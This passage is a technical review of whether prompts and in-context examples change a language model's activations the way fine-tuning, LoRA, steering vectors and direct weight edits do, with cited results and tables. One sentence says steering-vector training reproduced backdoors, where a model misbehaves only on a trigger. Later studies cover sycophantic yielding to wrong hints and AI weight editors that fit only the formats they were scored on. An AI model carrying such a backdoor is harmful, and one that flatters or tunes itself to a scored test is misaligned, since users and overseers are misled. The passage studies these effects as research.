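A fairer comparison with fine-tuning asks how well a single weight change can replace a prompt on many inputs. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, calculate such a change from a set of sample texts. If δᵢ is the prompt's effect on the attention output for token i, the best constant vector in the least-squares sense is the mean of the δᵢ. This is the prompt shift P, measured at the attention output. The best fixed matrix is

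(sum of Wδᵢaᵢᵀ) × (sum of aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

provided that the inverse exists. For the first two tokens in the example above, it gives [2 0; 2 0] again.

They applied both the vector and the matrix to every layer of Gemma 3 1B, then removed the instruction from the prompt.

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with fixed weight changes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply short lists of numbers | 100% | 100% |
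| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up entries in a new 4-item dictionary | 100% | 100% |
| Look up entries in a new 32-item dictionary | 100% | 91% |

Fixed changes can therefore replace some instructions almost completely, and the arithmetic tasks needed only ten sample texts. Fixed changes do much worse on capitals, and performance on the new dictionaries dropped significantly when the question was worded differently from the samples. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. A fixed change that works on one format may not reproduce the prompt's effect on another.

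The fixed matrix combines many rank-one updates, so it can have a high rank. Real fine-tuning updates also have a high rank, at least by a simple count. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that an SFT update used 97% of the available directions, counting every direction with at least 1% of the strongest one's strength. But pure noise scored 99.6% on the same measure. The update was more concentrated than noise, with 4.2% of its total squared size in its strongest direction, 6.6 times the figure for noise. That share would be 100% for a rank-one update, such as the prompt's update for a single token. A single-token update is therefore very different from a trained update, and only an aggregate over many tokens makes a sensible comparison.

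### A weight change as an activation shift

We can also start from a weight change and ask what it does to the activations. If training changes a matrix from W to W + ΔW, the output for an input h changes by exactly ΔW h. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend this to the kind of MLP that most current models use,

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

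Here φ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If steering adds a small vector Δh to the input, the two products inside m change by W_g Δh and W_u Δh. If training changes the weights slightly, these products change by ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. To first order (ignoring products of two small changes), the effects on the output have the same form, except that training also adds ΔW_d m.

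Adila and colleagues conclude that steering before the MLP can reproduce most of the effect of a small weight change, but not the last term. An exact match is harder than this suggests, because a single vector Δh would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h, which usually gives many more equations than unknowns. Adding a vector after the whole block avoids this problem. For any single input, the vector that gives an exact match is the fine-tuned activation minus the original one, the same difference that F averages over questions.

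The first-order approximation is accurate only for small changes. If φ is the identity and both factors in m grow by 1%, their product grows by 2.01%, close to the predicted 2%. If both grow by 50%, the product grows by 125%, but the approximation predicts 100%. Small weight changes can also add up over the layers to a very large shift, as in the mathematics models of Peng and colleagues. The approximation may therefore hold within each layer and still fail for the whole network.

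### When one vector is enough

Steering normally adds the same vector to every input, whereas ΔW h depends on h. Let μ be the average activation over all inputs. The shift then splits into

ΔW h = ΔW μ + ΔW(h − μ).

The first term is the same for every input, so steering with one vector can reproduce a weight change to the extent that the second term is small.

A rank-1 LoRA adapter adds a column b times a row rᵀ to a weight matrix, so it shifts the matrix's output for an input h by b(r · h). This shift always lies along b, but its length varies with h. If r · h is between 9.5 and 10.5 for all inputs, the adapter adds nearly the same vector to each output. If r · h is 10 for medical questions and 0 for everything else, the adapter changes the output only for medical questions, and no constant vector can match it. At higher ranks, the direction of the shift can also vary with the input.

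Some training comes close to adding a constant vector to the activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that act on the implications of facts scattered through their training data. It found that in many published cases, LoRA training had essentially added one steering vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same generalisation. This also worked for backdoors, where a model should misbehave only when a trigger appears, because later layers are nonlinear and can respond differently to the same vector depending on the input.

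Mathematics training gives a similar result. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. Where a gap remained, LoRA usually closed it, which suggests that the rest of the improvement required a shift that varied with the input.

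Adila and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with methods that change a model's activations on six tasks. One method learned a constant vector for each layer, and another learned a rank-1 shift that depended on the input. In Llama-3.1-8B, constant vectors scored 86.6% on a commonsense test, slightly above full fine-tuning at 86.4%. In Gemma 3 1B, they scored 74.2% on a set of yes-or-no questions, far below full fine-tuning at 83.3%, while the input-dependent shift reached 83.1%. Whether a constant vector is enough to match full fine-tuning therefore depends on the task and the model. A good score doesn't prove that full fine-tuning itself adds a constant, since two different changes can produce equally accurate answers.

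### Does a prompt act as one added vector?

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* fitted five maps between pairs of prompts. The constant vector explained the most, especially in early layers, while the more flexible maps added most in the middle and later layers. General linear mixing of the coordinates contributed the second most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scaling of each axis and nonlinear changes contributed least.

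The balance varied between models and prompts. OPT-2.7B, an older model, relied less on a constant vector in its early layers than Llama 3 or Qwen3 did. Switching between two specific questions, such as whether a text expresses joy or sadness, involved more rotation and mixing than switching between open-ended ones.

A constant vector is thus a good first approximation to a prompt, and a linear map that mixes coordinates is a better one. Allowing nonlinear changes helped only a little more. If a prompt turns an activation h into Mh + c, its shift is

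(M − I)h + c,

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. This is the kind of shift that a fixed change to a weight matrix and a bias can produce. So although the exact theorem requires new weights for each token, one fixed change might come close over a limited range of inputs.

This evidence has limits. The maps connect two prompted conditions, whereas P compares a prompt with no prompt. They cover only the last prompt token, a position with far less variety than all the tokens of a response. The prompts were instructions without examples, so the results may not apply to the in-context learning that Dai and colleagues analysed. The nonlinear map was a small network with one hidden layer, and a larger one might have explained more. The fitted maps mostly still worked when the prompt was reworded, but they worked only partly on other datasets, much as the fixed updates of Mazzawi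 and colleagues depended on the format of their samples.

### Why training may find a different change

Where the formula's conditions hold, there is a weight change for each token that exactly reproduces the prompt's effect. Gradient training is not guaranteed to find that change or the best fixed approximation to it. Mazzawi and colleagues obtained their update by fitting the activations of the prompted model. Ordinary SFT does not use those activations. It only raises the probability of the example responses, and many different weight changes can do that equally well.

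Weight changes that reproduce a prompt's effect on the output can differ in how closely they match its effect on the middle layers. The layer-by-layer updates of Goldwaser and colleagues, computed for a given token, reproduce that token's prompted activations after every block. The shift from the prompt and the shift from the weight change therefore have a cosine of 1 at every layer. The researchers also point out that changing only the final layer could in theory reproduce the prompt's whole effect on the output, in which case the weight change would cause no shift at layer 16.

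There is some evidence that training tends towards similar solutions when it adjusts both weights and activations. Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and a steering adapter together, and the two produced highly correlated shifts unless the researchers forced them to differ. They attribute this to both adapters starting by reducing the same errors on the same data. A prompt is not produced by reducing those errors, so this gives no reason to expect the same agreement between a flattery prompt and a flattery adapter. The theory allows a cosine anywhere from near 0 to 1, and only measurement can narrow that range.

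## Learning a task from examples in the prompt or by training

Simple tasks, such as rating reviews or naming capitals, allow the cleanest comparison of the activation shifts caused by prompting and by fine-tuning. A researcher can put a set of examples in the prompt, train a copy of the model on the same set, and measure how closely the two shifts match. This is harder with character traits, because a trait prompt is usually a written instruction whose content differs from that of the training data.

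### SimAOU, an early measure

In 2022, Dai and colleagues ran this comparison to test their theory that in-context learning (ICL) is implicit fine-tuning. They used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. In three of the datasets, the task is to rate film reviews. In the other three, it is to classify sentences as objective or subjective, news articles by topic, and pairs of statements by whether one follows from the other. For ICL, they put up to 32 examples before the query. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the same examples in the same order, taking one step on each.

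Their main measure is SimAOU, short for "similarity of the attention output updates". Let h be the output of one layer's attention part at the last token, scaled to a standard length, and let h₀ be its value with no examples and no training. Then

SimAOU = cos(h_ICL − h₀, h_FT − h₀).

They averaged this over all queries and layers and got 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one. Replacing the fine-tuning update with a random one gave 0.002 and −0.001. They concluded that ICL tends to change attention outputs in the same direction as fine-tuning.

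The scores are far above the random baseline, but they correspond to angles of 79 and 77 degrees. The scores also varied a lot. On film reviews with five possible ratings, the smaller model scored 0.080 and the larger one 0.323.

Dai and colleagues also compared the models' answers. ICL correctly answered 86% and 89% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected in the two models. This overlap is weak evidence that the methods agree, because ICL was right more often overall. On reviews with two possible ratings, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with ICL. A method with 92.7% accuracy will usually be right on most of the few queries that another method corrects. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the low cosine may partly reflect weak training.

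Another measure, SimAM, compares attention maps, which here are the last token's attention scores for the query's other tokens before the softmax. The average cosine similarity between ICL's scores and the original model's was 0.338 in the smaller model and 0.355 in the larger one. The similarity between ICL's scores and the fine-tuned model's was higher, at 0.442 and 0.434.

### What an untrained model scores

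Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) instead used a transformer with random weights as the baseline in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. Such a model has never learned to use examples in a prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must come from the architecture, the text or the similarity measure.

They first removed a flaw in SimAOU. Dai and colleagues scaled the attention outputs before subtracting them, which can make unrelated updates look similar. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and ICL and fine-tuning add random vectors r and r′. Each has length √3 and is at right angles to z and to the other. Both new outputs have length 2, so scaling them to length 1 and subtracting z gives

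(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2.

Both differences contain −z/2, so the cosine between them is 1/4, which is higher than either of the original average scores. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removing the scaling lowered average SimAOU from 0.187 to 0.102.

SimAM compares the attention scores themselves, not the changes in them, so its result depends on the size of the update. For example, suppose the original scores are (10, 0) and ICL changes them to (10, 1). A training run that moves them further in the same direction, to (10, 10), has a cosine of only 0.77 with ICL, while one that moves them slightly in the opposite direction, to (10, −1), has a cosine of 0.98. A researcher could therefore change the result by changing the learning rate, which affects the size of the update. To avoid this, Deutch and colleagues subtracted the original scores from both the ICL scores and the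 trained scores before calculating the cosine.

They compared the pretrained and untrained models on five of the six datasets, using the corrected measures.

| Dataset | SimAOU, pretrained | SimAOU, untrained | Corrected SimAM, pretrained | Corrected SimAM, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings (SST-2) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Film reviews, five ratings (SST-5) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
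| Film reviews (MR) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Objective or subjective (Subj) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Does one statement follow from another? (CB) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The average SimAOU was 0.09 for both the pretrained and the untrained model, so pretraining did not increase it. The attention maps are slightly better evidence for a real link. Their average similarity was 0.22 for the pretrained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, but most of that gap comes from one dataset.

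Deutch and colleagues also gave a reason to expect ICL and ordinary training to differ. In ICL, a layer's output can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in ordinary training a layer's update also depends on later layers, because the error signal passes back through them. They tried removing this backward flow by training each layer to predict the next token directly from its own output, using only its own error. Average SimAOU rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and corrected SimAM from 0.267 to 0.336. The original SimAM fell from 0.435 to 0.283, so the two versions of SimAM gave opposite results on whether the new method was closer to ICL. The new method also made larger updates, and the researchers could not rule out that this caused the improvement.

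### Objections from real pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that much of the support for the theory comes from unrealistic models. Some studies train a transformer only to solve one family of problems, such as linear regression, from examples in its prompt. Others choose weights by hand so that attention performs a gradient step. Neither shows that a model trained on ordinary text learns from its prompt by gradient descent.

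One such construction, scaled up to the size of LLaMA-7B, would need more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA's real matrices are much less sparse. Shen and colleagues also examined successive checkpoints of GPT-J. Its ability to classify news from examples hardly changed while its weights kept changing, so ICL probably does not depend on one precise arrangement of weights.

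Shen and colleagues' other main argument is that ICL is sensitive to the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch is not, because it averages the examples' gradients. They conclude that the two cannot be the same algorithm. Deutch and colleagues reply that training on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, also depends on order. This answers the logical point, but Shen and colleagues had tested SGD and Adam, which can depend on order. Across ten orderings of eight news examples, ICL's output probabilities still varied considerably more than those of the trained models.

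Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens under ICL and after training. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two ICL prompts with the same examples in a different order. However, training on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy on news topics, compared with 69% for training on 512, so some of the difference may come from the trained model not having learned the task.

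### A comparison at similar accuracy

A fairer test needs trained models that do the task about as well as ICL. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, come close with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers. Their six tasks were giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, translating an English word into French, doubling a number, and adding 7 to a number. They gave each method the same 16 examples and tested it on 114 to 190 new items per task.

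The researchers changed the weights with four gradient-based methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, a rank-one update to a single matrix, and context distillation, which trains the model to give the same output probabilities without examples in the prompt as it gives with them. They also asked four AI systems to edit the weights directly. These systems could run the small model up to 50 times and change any weight, but could not use gradients. The researchers did not mention in-context learning or task vectors to them.

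For each layer, Skianis and Likas averaged the shift at the final prompt token over the test items, separately for ICL and for the changed weights, and computed the cosine between the two averages. The table gives the mean cosine over layers, starting with the first layer that the method changed. The last column shows accuracy when the query used a question-and-answer format instead of the original "Input" and "Output" labels.

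| Method | Accuracy | Cosine with the ICL shift | Accuracy in the new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 1 | 89.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5% | 0.41 | 56.0% |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 0.43 | 59.6% |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 0.42 | 61.9% |
| Rank-one training | 88.2% | 0.54 | 48.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as editor | 88.5% | 0.70 | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as editor | 90.4% | 0.67 | 31.1% |
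| Gemini 4 Argon as editor | 93.0% | 0.71 | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra as editor | 92.6% | 0.51 | 12.8% |

The cosines were higher after the last layer, at 0.72 to 0.82 for the gradient methods and 0.67 to 0.87 for the editors. A random edit with the same size and pattern as Fable 5.1's had an average cosine of 0.04 across layers.

The averages for different methods cover different layers. LoRA and full fine-tuning changed every layer, so their averages include the early ones. Rank-one training changed one matrix at least a third of the way through the network, so its average excludes the early layers. This may explain some of rank-one training's higher score.

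The editors' accuracies cover only finished runs, and counting the unfinished ones lowers Opus 5.5's to 80.5%. The editors had also already learned the tasks, and they added their own examples in about half of the runs that the researchers checked. When the researchers restricted the editors to the 16 given examples, Gemini's accuracy fell to 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra's to 81.0%.

Context distillation is trained to match ICL's output probabilities. It gave the same answer as ICL on 83% of test items, but its average cosine with ICL across layers was only 0.42. This supports the theoretical point that a model can reproduce a prompt's outputs without reproducing the activations the prompt produces in the middle of the network.

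### Why the last layer agrees more

The last layer has less freedom to differ, because the model calculates its token scores directly from the normalised final activation. Qwen2.5-0.5B does this with about 152,000 token vectors, but an activation has only 896 numbers. If the token vectors span all 896 dimensions, two normalised activations that give every token the same probability must be identical, except possibly along a direction that raises all the scores equally.

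Accurate methods give similar probabilities for the answer, so their final activations have to be fairly similar too. Skianis and Likas likewise conclude that the last-layer cosine similarity shows that an update "ends where ICL ends". The similarity gives little information about how the model reached its answer, because activations in the middle layers don't have to be similar.

### The same direction with different behaviour

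The results for the new format show that a model can match ICL's shift in one setting without behaving like ICL in general. According to a separate AI model that classified the editors' explanations of their work, the main strategy in 89 of 138 runs was to add the task vector, the shift that the examples cause at the final prompt token. Most editors measured this vector by running the small model with and without the examples.

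The simplest edit reused a single unit in a feed-forward layer. The editor set the unit's input weights to detect the end of a prompt in the "Input" and "Output" format, and its output weights to add the task vector. The researchers found units of this kind in 32 of the 87 updates they examined. These updates typically shifted the residual stream 207 times as far on the task's prompts as on ordinary text.

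The high cosine comes from prompts that activate the detector. In a new format, the detector is mostly inactive and helps the model little. ICL keeps its 89% because the prompt still contains examples. When Skianis and Likas tested five more formats, ICL scored 79.9% with examples rewritten in each format, compared with 29.8% for LoRA and at most 7.3% for the editors. ICL has an advantage in this test because its prompt includes examples in the new format, while a model with changed weights receives only the query.

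Telling GPT-6 Astra that it would be scored on four formats raised its average across them from 32% to 78%, but reduced its accuracy in the original format from 93% to 84%. It still scored only 21% on the five formats it had not seen, so it had learned to cover the listed formats more than to recognise the task in any form.

The detectors also respond more to the format than to the task. In 23 working updates of this type, the largest unit had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five and 0 on ordinary text. Edits for two tasks therefore interfere with each other. Adding together two edits that each worked alone reduced accuracy on one of the tasks to below 8% in nine of eleven pairs. The unedited model averaged 91% on pairs of tasks when its prompt contained 16 examples of each task.

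Other results show that a method's cosine with ICL does not reliably predict its accuracy. The researchers wrote a script that inserted a task vector with a single detector unit. Its shift had an average cosine of 0.87 with ICL's, higher than any method in the table, but its accuracy was only 59%. It worked on antonyms, capitals and past tenses but scored 37.5% on translation and almost nothing on arithmetic. After Gemini's edits, Llama-3.2-1B solved every test item in both arithmetic tasks, where ICL scored 83% and 81%. The cosines with the ICL shift were only 0.01 and 0.00, so the edited model seems to have solved the problems in a different way.

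### Testing the theory's rank-one update

Skianis and Likas also tested the rank-one formula of Dherin and colleagues, which reproduces the effect of a prompt exactly for one token. They calculated the update for each of the 16 queries, averaged the results and applied the average to two feed-forward matrices in one layer. Accuracy was 13% overall, with 59% on capitals and 0% on translation and both arithmetic tasks. The average cosine with ICL was 0.39.

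This tests one fixed approximation, so it does not contradict the exact theorem. The researchers tuned only the layer and the size of the update, and they caution that a better implementation might do more. They did not try the least-squares updates of Mazzawi and colleagues, which were more successful.

### Replacing a reasoning prompt

In an extension, the researchers tested whether an edit could replace an instruction. Adding "Let's think step by step" to school maths problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 40.8% to 59.0%. They gave two editors 16 worked solutions, without mentioning this phrase, and asked them to make the model solve problems from the prompt alone. Over four runs, the edited models averaged 59.1%, and adding the phrase to their prompts did not raise accuracy further.

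The edit was a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix. Across four runs, the cosine between the edit's shift and the phrase's shift was 0.95, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.16, so 0.95 was not typical. The run with 0.95 was also the most accurate, at 64%, but the run with 0.16 reached 57%. Nearly all answers from the edited models contained reasoning, so several different shifts can make a model reason.

### Training on ICL's activations first

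If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally produces the answer through a different internal computation than in-context learning (ICL), forcing it to use ICL's computation might change what the model learns. To test whether the computations differ, *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on the same examples used for ICL, then compared the two methods' attention outputs at the answer tokens. The cosine similarity was low in the middle layers and higher near the first and last layers.

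The researchers then added a step called ICL activation alignment (IA2) before SFT. The model answers each training question with the other training examples in its prompt, and the researchers record its attention outputs. They then remove the examples from the prompt and train the adapter to reproduce those outputs for the same answer. Finally, they run ordinary SFT on the correct answers. The procedure uses no additional labelled data.

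With four training examples, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on film reviews with two possible ratings from 65.2% to 90.4%, compared with 85.4% for ICL. It also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.06. The gains were smaller on tasks with longer answers. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.6% on school maths and from 50.4% to 55.3% on algebra, but ICL was still better at both, with 76.4% and 60.4%. In one test, where the model was trained on one source of news and tested on another, accuracy fell from 31.8% to 27.9%.

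Both procedures end with the same SFT on the same examples, so they differ only in the weights from which SFT starts. Weights that behave more like ICL therefore existed, but ordinary training did not reach them. Closer agreement with ICL's activations was generally associated with better calibration, but not always with better accuracy. On free-form science questions, aligning activations with ICL's without SFT scored 6.9%, while ICL scored 37.5%.

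Mishra and colleagues also compared the directions that the adapters' weights use. Adapters trained with both steps shared 39% of these directions with adapters trained on alignment alone, while ordinary SFT adapters shared almost none with either group. They interpret this as evidence that SFT alone can hardly reach the directions learned through alignment. This comparison is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because the two-step adapters start from the aligned weights and may keep some of their directions. Adapters trained on the same data can also have low overlap, as the retrained adapters did in the 134-trait project.

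### How the two routes arrange the inputs

*IA2* compares activations for the same input, whereas *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* examines how activations for different inputs relate to each other. In its task, a model sorts pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes with the invented names "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line separates the classes when the pairs are plotted on a grid. Because there are only 10,000 possible inputs, the researchers could test them all and see exactly where a model's boundary lay.

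The researchers gave Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per class, either in its prompt or as training data. The model learned at similar speeds with both methods and reached similar accuracy on new inputs. Within each model, the researchers then took the activations at the last token of each query and calculated the cosine between them for every pair of inputs.

In-context learning (ICL) and fine-tuning produced similar activation patterns in the early layers. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had gathered in two opposite directions, one for each class, and differed little within a class. With ICL, activations for different number pairs stayed more distinct throughout the network. ICL also made the activations for inputs that had appeared as examples resemble each other, regardless of class.

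LoRA caused less collapse than full fine-tuning, but its pattern was still much closer to that of full fine-tuning than to that of ICL. Freezing the weights that turn the final activation into token scores did not prevent the collapse. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between ICL and fine-tuning.

The models also generalised differently. With few examples, ICL tended to extend a label along the row or column of a number it had already seen. It also favoured a diagonal boundary, as if classifying by which number was larger. When the examples strictly alternated between the classes, ICL continued the alternation regardless of the numbers, so it gave every query the same label. Fine-tuning also had some biases, but it favoured the diagonal less strongly. The study does not show that the differences in activations caused these differences in behaviour, and it covers only a few simple classification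 tasks.

### How these results fit together

The studies compared different quantities at different points in the network.

| Study | What it compares | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Changes in attention output, for each query | Average over all layers | Cosines of 0.186 and 0.225 |
| Deutch and colleagues | The same, without scaling first | Average over all layers | 0.102, with similar values in an untrained model |
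| Skianis and Likas | Average shift in the residual stream | Average over the layers affected, and after the last layer | 0.41 to 0.54, and 0.72 to 0.82, for gradient training |
| Mishra and colleagues | Attention outputs themselves, for each token | Each layer | Low in the middle, higher near both ends |
| *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* | Similarities between inputs within each model | Each layer | Similar early on, different from the middle layers |

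Layer depth explains part of the difference, because only the final activation has to produce the answer. Gröger and colleagues also found closer agreement in later layers.

Measuring only attention outputs can miss agreement between the overall effects of prompting and training on the residual stream, because a prompt acts through attention, whereas weight updates can act elsewhere. Suppose the examples make attention add a vector v at layer 10, while training makes the feed-forward part add the same v at layer 14. From layer 14 onwards, both residual streams have shifted by v, so the cosine between the shifts is 1. But the attention outputs at layer 10 differ, and those at layer 14 don't contain the training's contribution.

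Averaging the shifts also raises the cosine similarity between them. Skianis and Likas averaged each shift over more than 100 test items before comparing them, while the studies of attention outputs compared single queries or tokens.

An average can even hide the collapse that the number-sorting study found. For example, activations might have three coordinates, which represent readiness to give a label, which label it is, and the details of the input. Before either intervention, every input has the activation (0, 0, d), where d is 2 for half of each class and −2 for the other half. ICL changes these to (3, 1, d) for one class and (3, −1, d) for the other. Fine-tuning changes them to (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), which removes the details. The average activation for each class is the same after either intervention, because d averages to zero within each class.

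Fine-tuning and ICL both produce an average shift of (3, 0, 0), so the cosine between their average shifts is 1. But two inputs from the same class with different values of d now have a cosine of 1 under fine-tuning and 6/14, or 0.43, under ICL. The two methods can therefore move a model towards the same kind of answer while keeping different amounts of information about the question.

Differences in the data and in how well training worked also matter. Gröger and colleagues, who found that the shared parts of the shifts were almost at right angles, put four question-answer pairs in the prompt but trained the LoRA adapter on 160 answers. Dai and colleagues used the same examples for both methods, but the model usually learned much less from them through fine-tuning than through prompting. Low agreement in either study could come partly from differences in what the models learned, not only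 from whether they learned it through the prompt or the weights.

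## Character traits and biases induced by prompts and by training

The 134-trait project on Qwen3.5-4B derived the prompts and training data for each trait from the same text to limit differences in their content. A study of Llama-3.1-8B examined a bias, the tendency to accept a user's wrong hint. It also added each activation shift to the original model and found that shifts in similar directions can have very different effects.

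### One description, used twice

The project's traits are single adjectives, such as "bold", "neat" and "sycophantic". A hundred come from a standard list in personality psychology, with twenty for each of the five main dimensions of personality, and 34 come from a larger lexicon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 120 to 200 words about each trait, as the persona-curvature wiki's *Constitution generation* describes. Each text begins "You are" and covers how the character thinks, speaks and behaves under pressure. Claude was instructed to include the trait's drawbacks as well as its benefits. It could also refuse a word that did not name a character trait, and the project dropped six words this way.

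For the prompted condition, the project used this description as the system prompt. For the trained condition, a teacher model used the same description to write answers to 445 prompts, along with rejected answers from a character with the opposite trait. According to the persona-curvature wiki's *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), the project then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for each trait, mainly by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. Unlike the prompt, the training therefore contrasts each trait with its opposite.

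The project ran each adapter without a system prompt, so the description could affect it only through the weights. The model wrote up to 96 tokens in answer to each of the 64 test questions. *What the adapters do to activations* gives these results for layer 16:

| Measure | Response tokens | User's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the adapter's shift relative to the prompt's (median) | 1.01 | 0.26 |
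| Cosine between prompt and adapter, same trait (mean) | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Cosine between prompt and adapter, different traits (mean) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Fraction of the prompt's shift recovered (median) | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Correlation between the adapters' and the prompts' patterns of trait similarity | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between the patterns in the adapters' shifts and in their weights | 0.87 | 0.92 |

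On response tokens, the adapters moved the activations as far as the prompts did, but the adapters' shifts had a larger component perpendicular to the prompts' shifts than along them.

The match was still specific to the trait in many cases. For 43 traits, the adapter for the prompt's trait had the highest cosine of the 134 adapters. Its average rank across all traits was 5. At layer 24, it ranked first for 68 traits. Some traits are near-synonyms, such as "organized" and "systematic", so ranking second or third may not be a serious mismatch.

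Training also shifted the activations somewhat differently from prompting. At every layer, the similarities among the adapters' shifts matched the similarities among the adapters' weights more closely than they matched the similarities among the prompts' shifts. The 40 main directions of the prompts' shifts contained 64% of the variance of the adapters' shifts, compared with 1.5% for 40 random directions. About a third of the variance among the adapters' shifts therefore lay outside the prompts' main directions.

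The adapters recovered very little of the prompts' shifts on the user's tokens, because the adapters' shifts there were both short and poorly aligned with the prompts' (0.26 × 0.18 is about 0.05). This is probably because a system prompt puts the character description before the question, so attention can carry information about the character to every token of the question. The adapter has no such text, and its training rewarded only changes to the answers. On response tokens, some of the agreement arises because the two versions of the model wrote similar text.

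### Combining a prompt with an adapter

The project also ran all 256 combinations of 16 adapters and their 16 corresponding prompts. *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16* reports how far each combination moved the activations along the prompt's trait-specific shift, after subtracting the shared components. With the prompt alone counted as 1, the adapter alone reached 0.70 and the two together reached 1.18, well below the 1.70 that simple addition would give. If the trait-specific parts of the two shifts are about equally long, the 0.70 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.7 between them for these 16 traits.

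A general limit on how far the activations move is a more likely explanation for this than the prompt and the adapter sharing a route specific to each trait. If a shared route were the cause, the shifts for unrelated traits should add up, but they did not. When the prompt and the adapter came from different personality dimensions, the best fit to the combined shift was 0.68 times the adapter's shift plus 0.62 times the prompt's. Simple addition would give weights of 1 and 1.

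The limit may come from the answers themselves, since 96 tokens can express only so much personality. On the user's tokens, before the model had written anything, the weights were 0.96 and 0.92. These weights support the explanation only weakly, because the adapters barely changed the activations on those tokens, and small changes tend to add up anyway.

In 22 combinations, the adapter and the prompt had opposing traits, and the activations moved on average about half as far as usual towards each trait (0.50 for the prompt's and 0.52 for the adapter's). This could not happen if the traits' directions were exactly opposite, because moving towards one would mean moving away from the other. Traits with opposite meanings can therefore have directions that are far from opposite.

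Pairs differed greatly, which the average does not show. An organised prompt overrode a disorganised adapter, with a movement of 0.82 towards the prompt's trait and 0.17 away from the adapter's. An anxious adapter overrode a relaxed prompt, and the combined shift had a cosine of 0.83 with the adapter's shift and 0.35 with the prompt's.

### How far these results extend

The project's write-up is a working draft from 8 September 2026, and Claude compiled the persona-curvature wiki (2026) from the project's code, outputs and notes. The measurements cover one small model, one training recipe and one random starting point for the adapters. All 64 test questions were also in the adapters' training data.

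Using the same description for both methods removes one difference between them, but it can also make their shifts agree for reasons unrelated to the trait. If the description of "bold" happened to recommend short sentences, both the prompt and the training data would shorten the model's sentences, and the two shifts would agree partly because of that. The cosine of 0.60 may therefore be higher than it would be if the prompt and the dataset for a trait came from independent sources. According to the draft, independent descriptions and new questions would make a stronger test.

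*Activation-space analyses* also lists among its limits that it did not measure behaviour. The project kept only a few answers from each condition and graded none of them. *Persona Cartography* (2026), whose approach the project adapted, provides separate evidence that such adapters work. It tested trait adapters on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that increasing an adapter's strength mostly produced steadily more of its trait. But this does not show whether the behaviour comes from the part of the adapter's shift that the prompt shares or from the rest.

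### Yielding to a wrong hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured models' behaviour as well as directions in their activations. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Other hints were a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example that gave the same question a wrong answer.

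The original model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant. In plain text, it already followed hints on 83% of questions. In chat format, it did so much less often, but it also answered only 3% of questions correctly without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. It followed hints more often in chat format after SFT on the 939,000 examples of the Tulu-3 dataset, and also when the prompt included eight ordinary dialogue turns, none containing a hint, before the question.

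Gupta and colleagues measured the shift from each intervention at the last prompt token, where the answer begins. They used questions without hints, so the shifts contain no reaction to a hint. The cosine between the SFT shift and the dialogue shift was 0.64 at layer 12 and 0.72 at layer 14.

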